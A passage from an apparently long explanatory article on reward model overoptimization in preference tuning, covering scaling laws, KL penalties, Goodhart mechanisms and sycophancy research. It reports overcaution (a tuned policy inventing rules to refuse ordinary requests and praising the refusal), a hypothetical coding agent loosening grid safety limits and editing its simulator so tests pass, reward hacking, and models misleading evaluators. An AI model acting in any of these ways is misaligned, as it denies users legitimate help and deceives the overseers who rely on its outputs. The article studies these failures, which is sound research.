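| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score for a single question varies erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person who knows the riddle.

Gao and colleagues plotted the averages against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When a policy has moved only slightly, moving twice as far in the same direction roughly doubles the change in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so early gains are close to a straight line in d. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well, measured from the starting policy's average:

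best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* describes how fast quality improves at first, and *b* describes how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. Larger proxies had smaller values of *b*. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted proxies of every size.

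Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It predicted the results of a later experiment well, up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw near zero nats, where its slope becomes infinite, so it is least reliable for very lightly tuned models. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

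### Where the curves peak

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b)

where the gold reward is a² / (4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gold reward is b × d.

Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance at which that gain peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at e (about 2.7) times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

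Take some invented constants, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.25 for reinforcement learning:

| KL (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.01 |
| 49 | out of reach | – | 0.79 |
| 121 | out of reach | – | 0.01 |

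Both methods reach about the same peak answer quality, but best-of-n does so at 4 nats and reinforcement learning at about 16. At 9 nats, more optimization makes the answers worse with best-of-n but still improves them with reinforcement learning.

The constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to make them worse. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning starts each step where the last one ended, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

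Some changes to a policy, such as a shift between two equally good phrasings, add to the KL divergence without affecting either reward. A well-aimed change can greatly affect behavior while adding very few nats. KL divergence is therefore a useful measure of optimization within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. A developer who finds that best-of-n starts to harm answers at 4 nats can't conclude that PPO will start to harm them at the same point. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Even then, PPO at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward later peaked higher.

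### What moves the peak

Training proxies on more comparisons improved the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

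Gao and colleagues also calculate what k rounds of tuning would achieve if developers retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds, a and b stayed the same, and the distances d added up:

gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

Under these assumptions, the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. With the constants in the table, four rounds would raise the best gold reward from about 1 to about 4. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. Resetting the reference model, as described earlier, is a different procedure because it adds no new judgments.

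### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They tried seven penalty weights for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rates served as the gold reward.

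For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models did best about a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, then got worse.

The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while larger models overoptimized less. IPO with the largest model showed little or no overoptimization. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect. The results may differ because in DPO the policy also acts as its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

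Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one judgment that A beats B and one that B beats A. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the tuned model also does so. The tuned model could give each half the time, or it could almost always give C, which no judge has seen, and split the rest evenly between A and B. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability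 onto sequences outside the data. The limit from effective support, that training can reinforce only answers the model samples, therefore applies less fully to DPO, which can make an answer more common without anyone having sampled or rewarded it.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. In its simplified model, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of those answers relevant. If a policy has a budget of K nats and the data contain M comparisons, then

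average gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

The part with K describes how much selection a KL budget allows. Raising the average of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by g requires a KL divergence of at least g² / (2σ²) nats, so K nats can raise it by at most σ × √(2K).

The part with M describes how much can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even with perfect use of the data, the result can be no better than the best of those answers, and the best of m normal draws is about σ × √(2 ln m) above the average.

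Suppose p is one in 1,000 and there are 300,000 comparisons. The data can then support at most ln 601, or 6.4 nats, of optimization, which limits the gain to 3.6σ. A budget of 4 nats would lower that limit to 2.8σ, but a budget above 6.4 nats would not raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 nats and raise the limit to 4.2σ.

The bound holds for any method of using the comparisons. For both noiseless and noisy labels, the paper constructs cases in which a policy achieves a gain of the same order as the bound. But as the budget grows, the bound levels off instead of falling. If the proxy were the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, a larger budget could never lower the expected gold reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from trained reward models falling short of that ideal.

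To test the dependence on M, the paper used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, it drew 8,192 answers from a fixed model. It applied best-of-n for many values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats) and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 percent for a line in √M and 57 percent for a line in M, so returns clearly diminish fast. A line in ln M explained 99.0 percent, too close to the proposed √(ln M) law to tell the two apart. When the labels had no noise, the two larger proxies gave clearer evidence for √(ln M). When random noise reversed about a third of the labels in another test, the law still explained roughly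 95 to 96 percent of the variation.

The result held for best-of-n and for the approximate tilted policy described earlier, but neither involves training a policy, so it doesn't show that PPO would follow the same law. Developers also can't calculate a safe KL budget directly from the formula, because nobody knows p for real prompts. Real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones, which the assumption of independent rewards captures only through p.

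### Does a KL penalty prevent overoptimization?

When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A policy that had moved 10 nats was about equally good with or without a penalty during training. The penalty is usually meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In these experiments, it made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have done. It also increased the proxy reward at a given distance without increasing the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

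Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, obtained a similar result with language models that grade answers from 0 to 9. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to predict its grades, then used that judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. They saw similar reward hacking with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. But a larger judge delayed the fall in gold reward and generally raised the peak, as larger reward models had done for Gao and colleagues.

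*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the opposite about the penalty. It trained three sizes of model on general instructions and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare their answers with reference answers:

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
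| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. This favors policies whose reward would hardly change if their weights changed slightly, on the theory that narrow spikes in the proxy reward are more likely to be errors. The method does not limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

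The difference was larger on grade-school mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. It rose to 55.5 percent with a KL penalty and to 67.8 percent with gradient regularization. When a program checked the answers, the penalty gave the larger model no benefit and reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52 to 44 percent.

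### Why the penalty experiments disagree

Clipping may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping acts as an implicit penalty on moving away from a recent policy, which also slows movement away from the original one. Liu and colleagues' algorithm clips updates in a similar way. The gradient regularization experiments made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and an explicit penalty could have a larger one. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of clipping.

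The KL penalty weights (β) that Liu and colleagues tried may also have been too small. At β = 0.1, a gain of 4 points on a scale from 0 to 9 offsets the penalty for 40 nats of KL divergence. GRPO also rescales rewards, which weakens the penalty further when the answers' grades are within a point of each other. A much larger β would presumably have prevented the reward hacking, since a large enough penalty keeps the model from changing at all, but it might also have prevented any improvement.

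Early stopping doesn't explain the benefit that the gradient regularization paper found. The paper stopped every run early based on its win rate, so a penalty that only had the same effect as early stopping should have made little difference. However, it also tuned the strength of each penalty, which it couldn't do for runs without one. Some of the 8.6-point advantage for the largest model might therefore come from picking the best of several penalized runs.

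The same paper's results with resets, described earlier, suggest that answer quality depends on more than distance from the original model. In summarizing Reddit posts, resets beat every fixed penalty weight even at similar distances. They raised the win rate of one 1-billion-parameter model from 62 to 78 percent but made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family.

A penalty also preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the automatic checker accepted the right product and one wrong answer. The tilted policy keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, so in theory training should leave the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones at about 13 percent.

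In actual training, when each problem had its own acceptable wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the share of accepted wrong answers by about 10 percentage points. The problems share the same weights, so training on the 63 problems where a given wrong answer was rejected also made the model less likely to give it on the one problem where it was accepted. A penalty with β = 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy was 82 percent instead of 98. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, no problem trained the model to avoid it, and training without a penalty at a larger step size raised the share by about 60 percentage points.

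Li and colleagues conclude that a penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. Their model is tiny and its errors are artificial, but the conclusion fits the mathematics results above. There, the penalty helped when the judge accepted the same trick on every problem, which resembles the shared wrong answer in their model. When a program checked the answers, the penalty mostly held back learning.

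The penalty could also be measuring the wrong kind of change in the policy. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that KL penalties on token probabilities reduce reward hacking but also block useful changes. They found that hacked answers were extreme outliers in the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. Their method penalizes those outliers and leaves the policy freer to change in other ways.

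### Falling quality and oracle arguments

In most of the experiments, moderate optimization against a flawed proxy improved answers by the gold standard, and answers got worse only with stronger optimization. Arguments about reward-maximizing oracles leave out this initial improvement. The proxy was flawed from the beginning, so we can't tell whether a given amount of tuning will make answers worse just from knowing that a score is exploitable.

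Developers can measure where answer quality begins to decline only with gold judgments, because the proxy reward keeps rising past that point and other training statistics are little help. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor accuracy at ranking answers predicted the win rate. Liu and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted the results of training a policy against the first judge.

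The measurements also cover far less optimization than a maximizer would apply. Best-of-60,000 sampling reaches about 10 nats from the reference model. A maximizer that always gives one 500-token answer would be about 500 nats away if the reference model chose each token of that answer 37 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues' formulas predict ever-greater losses as d increases, but no best-of-n experiment can check them at that distance.

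Average quality can fall gradually even when the model's behavior on each prompt changes abruptly, because the changes can happen at different values of β for different prompts. In the earlier example of the tilted policy, the probability of an influencing answer rose from 7 percent to 97 percent as β fell from 1 to 0.25.

A fall in gold reward is also not evidence of strategic influence. The tornado answer scored well because the proxy made a mistake, and the policy didn't need to represent the proxy or plan to mislead it. Nobody read the answers during optimization, so an answer couldn't have gained reward by changing what people believed or did. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

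Successful influence might not lower the gold reward. Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and that reasoned before grading. The gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, with no sign of overoptimization. When they read one policy's answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests. It invented a rule that forbade the request and added a note that praised the refusal, and the gold judge gave such an answer 9 out of 9.

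## Why mild optimization can help and strong optimization harm

A reward model's mistakes are there from the first step of training, yet answers usually improve before they get worse. Several proposed explanations differ on what must be wrong with a proxy for optimization against it to cause harm.

### Selecting on noise

In the simplest account, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random noise, so a high score reflects partly quality and partly luck. If both parts have a normal distribution, Gao and colleagues show that for answers with proxy score s,

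average gold reward = mean gold + (s − mean proxy) × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. The table gives the average gold reward of the answer that best-of-n sampling picks, when gold rewards average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1:

| n | No noise | Noise with standard deviation 1 | Noise with standard deviation 2 |
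|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

In the bottom right case, the proxy score is 7.25, which overstates the gain fivefold. The gold reward still rises in every column.

The noise harms the tilted policy even less. The policy's weights are exp((gold + noise) / β) = exp(gold / β) × exp(noise / β), and because the noise is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't favor good or bad answers. At a given β, the policy therefore earns the same gold reward as it would with a perfect reward model. The noise only moves it further from its starting point, doubling the KL divergence when the variances are equal.

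Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't explain the measured declines in gold reward. For gold reward to fall, the errors must either follow a different distribution or depend on the answer's quality.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* summarizes David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of four mechanisms behind the law. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is the selection on noise just described. For example, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets tall players who are, on average, worse than their height suggests.

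In extremal Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but stops being true at some length. They think this mechanism is the main cause of the declines they measured.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy.

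The example of length is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the reference model's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the proxy rewards length, and

quality = −((length − 500) / 100)²

Tilting a normal distribution toward longer answers shifts its average and leaves its spread unchanged:

| KL (nats) | Average length | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 400 | −2 |
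| 2 | 500 | −1 |
| 4.5 | 600 | −2 |
| 8 | 700 | −5 |
| 18 | 900 | −17 |

Quality peaks at a KL divergence of 2 nats and returns to its starting level at 8. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality is d × (5.66 − 2d), the same form as the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. The proxy has no noise here, but it ranks answers well within the range that the reference model usually writes and badly outside it.

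The distinction affects which remedies work. In Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds of tuning, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons delays the later decline but does not reduce the part of the shortfall caused by noise.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

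exp(t × x) × P(reward > x) → infinity as x grows, for every t > 0

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy earns an average proxy reward above any chosen number while staying within any chosen KL divergence, however small. To construct one, take a very high threshold and raise the probability of exceeding it from almost nothing to slightly more than almost nothing. For example, let the chance of a reward above x be 1/x³:

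| Threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | KL (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | about 15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 15 |

Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 112 nats.

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference model in all but one answer in 100,000. If the true value of answers has light tails, the policy's average value is therefore about the same as the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which overstates the result that optimization achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls over-optimization "weak" Goodhart when it is useless and "strong" Goodhart when it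 is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines which one occurs.

The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They worry more about training methods that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme without increasing the divergence. We can't settle the matter by looking at the tilted policy, because with a heavy-tailed reward the average of exp(r / β) is infinite for every β, so no tilted policy exists.

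A bounded reward rules out the problem, but it can also misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent trained with one can learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens looked approximately normally distributed. So did the larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but the distribution of its scores on random strings was ambiguous.

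Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for the token sequences that the larger model would score highest. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and had to add heavy tails artificially for its experiments.

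Heavy tails are therefore a poor explanation for the declines seen so far. They remain possible in future systems, especially where the reward is something like profit. A sample of 16,000 also provides little evidence about answers that appear once in a billion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if true value has no upper limit. Real reward models appear to have light tails, yet gold reward falls, so they conclude that the errors must depend on quality.

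One of their examples needs very little dependence. True value has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Answers of middling value, between −1 and 1, get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. Now keep only answers whose proxy score passes a threshold:

| Lowest accepted proxy score | Average true value |
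|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

A low threshold removes bad answers. A high one fills the selection with mediocre answers that had lucky errors, because they outnumber the excellent answers that score as highly. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high thresholds as 0. It is actually 1, since among middling answers the better ones need less luck, but true value still doesn't grow with the threshold as it would under independence.)

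Influencing answers are a natural source of such dependence. An answer that misleads the rater has a large positive error because the rater scores it higher than it deserves.

### Proxies that work only near the reference model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the behavior of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. But a policy that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

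Weak optimization also needs a positive correlation. By the covariance rule described earlier, slight tilting raises the average gold reward if gold and proxy reward covary positively among answers to the same prompt, and lowers it if they covary negatively.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives two artificial examples. In the first, the proxy overrates bad outputs that are initially rare. Tilting the model toward outputs with high proxy scores raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but further tilting lowers it to 0.40. In the second, the proxy overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. The safety of mild optimization therefore depends on the proxy being right about common outputs.

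Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a guarantee for stronger optimization. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of (tuned probability / reference probability) − 1 under the tuned policy. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The square root is the most that a policy with that divergence from the reference policy could gain from the remainder alone.

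Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes more likely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to 1 percent adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. Shifting the lengths in the earlier example enough to add the same 0.08 nats adds only about 0.18 to the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore allows broad, gentle changes but discourages concentrating probability on a single rare answer, much as a quantilizer's cap does.

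In that example, length and quality have a correlation of 0.94 under the reference model. The bound guarantees an improvement up to about 1.7 nats, while the real improvement lasts until 8 nats. With a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee would end at about 0.3 nats. The guarantee ends early because the bound covers the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases a training method on this worst case, optimizing against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

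For language models, the measured benefit of the chi-squared penalty is small. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy:

| Training | True reward (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

The difference between the penalties was within the spread of the KL runs. In longer tasks, what the penalty measured mattered more. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the states the policy reaches worked much better there than penalizing changes in its actions. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

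### Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's catastrophe theorem

Under the theories so far, strong optimization can be useless or harmful, but they don't establish how bad it gets. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which full optimization is catastrophic. In the paper's setting, designers fix a proxy reward in advance, and it depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns how the world works and chooses a policy that maximizes this reward.

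They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the world or human preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to human preferences. They expect this value to be far lower, because such an agent would rearrange the world into something people never wanted. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V between the two baselines.

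Their example is a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. An incompetent agent couldn't have got these changes accepted.

The theorem gives the least information about true preferences that the proxy must contain if the agent is to reach the threshold:

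bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(V ‖ u)

The KL term compares two coin flips that succeed with probabilities V and u. Here, u is the value from maximizing an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. Attainability is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this average is highest.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a special case:

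1. Divide all outcomes into a million groups. The world makes one group attainable, and the designers don't know which.
2. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group.
3. For this outcome to be safe more often than chance, the proxy must contain information about that particular group.
4. Information about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designers have to supply it a million times over.

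If V is 0.5 and u is 0.001, each group takes about 4 bits, for a total of 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. If attainability is one in a billion, the designers need at least 4 billion comparisons.

### How much the theorem assumes

Step 4 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next one. The theorem also assumes that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes are attainable.

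Marklund and colleagues relax the first assumption in a second version, where outcomes fall into known cells and all outcomes in a cell have the same true reward. Different cells remain independent. The same formula holds, with the attainability of cells in place of that of single outcomes. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all.

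That argument is plausible for narrow cells but not for broad ones. If people value all the ordinary ways of keeping the lights on about equally, a capable agent can almost always reach some outcome in that cell, so attainability is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. How much information designers need depends on how broadly human judgments generalize, a question Marklund and colleagues leave to future work.

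Their estimate for the coding agent, millions or billions of terabytes, also seems too high. It starts from the terabytes needed to describe one particular outcome, but the theorem requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that takes about 10 bits.

Strong optimization causes harm only if the starting behavior is also much better than a typical attainable outcome. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a similar model without that gap, so a worthless proxy leaves the average reward unchanged at any KL budget. It is reasonable to assume the gap for agents that can remake their surroundings, and to assume a smaller one for text, since a pretrained model's answers are far better than most strings of words.

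### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' other main theorem concerns limited optimization, which they model by penalizing KL divergence from a uniform mix of the best uninformed policies, with an optimization pressure of 1/β. They prove that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a level of pressure, that make the agent do better than any uninformed policy. This requires only that some policies in the mix are sometimes better than others.

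The proof again uses selection on noise, with a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent normal noise. As pressure increases from zero, the true value initially rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure must increase the true value.

The result is called Goldilocks' Law, but it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. A given reward model might be wrong about common answers, and then mild optimization does harm. Where mild optimization does help, the gain may be tiny. The slope calculation also works for other starting distributions, including a pretrained model, but the improvement is then relative to that model, which may already flatter or mislead people.

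### Where this leaves the oracle argument

The catastrophe theorem applies well to an oracle that maximizes a fixed score for what happens after people read its answers, and applying it doesn't require identifying a particular dangerous answer such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's *e*. The theorem applies less well to standard preference tuning. The reward model scores text, and an answerer can write any text, so for a known prompt attainability is 1 and the large multiplier disappears. Unfamiliar prompts restore part of the multiplier, because designers must specify good answers to questions they haven't seen. Marklund and colleagues also leave open when a system is safe if its developers stop training early and deploy it with fixed weights, as they do with most assistants.

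In both the theories and the measurements, mild optimization of a flawed score need not make answers worse on average, but particular faults can still become more common. If raters reward accuracy, clarity and flattery, tuning can make answers more accurate and clearer overall while also making flattery more common.

None of the theories locates the turning point for a given model. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory comes closest, since developers could estimate r by having careful judges score a sample of the reference model's answers. But r is a correlation averaged over answers, so a disastrous answer that appears once in a million hardly affects it. The length example has a milder form of the same problem. If quality peaked at 400 words instead of 500, the best KL divergence would fall from 2 nats to 0.5, but the proxy reward would rise exactly as before.

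## Influence on the evaluator in preference-tuned models

A model that wins approval without deserving it is the closest real counterpart of the manipulating oracle. Preference tuning may have amplified a habit, making some way of answering more common because raters liked it. Or the model may have a strategy, predicting how the judge would react to several possible answers and giving the one with the best effect. Oracle arguments are mostly about strategies, but a habit and a strategy can produce the same flattering answer. To tell them apart, it helps to know whether the reference model already behaved like this, whether the behavior grew with optimization, and whether it could have arisen without planning.

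### Agreement with a user's mistake

Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of endorsing a user's false belief, is the simplest case. Shapira and colleagues proved covariance theorems that predict when tuning will increase it, and they also measured how often reward models favor it. They took questions with known answers, mostly from the TruthfulQA and TriviaQA benchmarks, and wrote prompts in which a user is mistaken about the answer. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

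In one experiment, a chat model answered each prompt 64 times under instructions to support the user and 64 times under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average than those written to be accurate. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

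The reward favored correcting the user on most prompts, so optimization should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts and more sycophantic on the others. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling from a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. As n grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

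They also found that a version of the same Llama model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version. This is weaker evidence, because they compared two existing models and did not train one against the reward models they had measured. The reward gaps may also reflect tone rather than agreement, since an instruction to support the user may produce a warmer or more confident response.

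The best-of-n result is a clear case of an amplified habit. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't have learned anything about the judge. The model already agreed with mistaken users some of the time, and selection made those answers more frequent.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how tuning a model affects its human evaluators. In their first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They tuned it with PPO, using one of two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models.

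In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model earned a reward of 1 for each program it wrote that passed the problem's two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 evaluators for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience for the coding task. The evaluators judged output from the models before and after tuning, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced it. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

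| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
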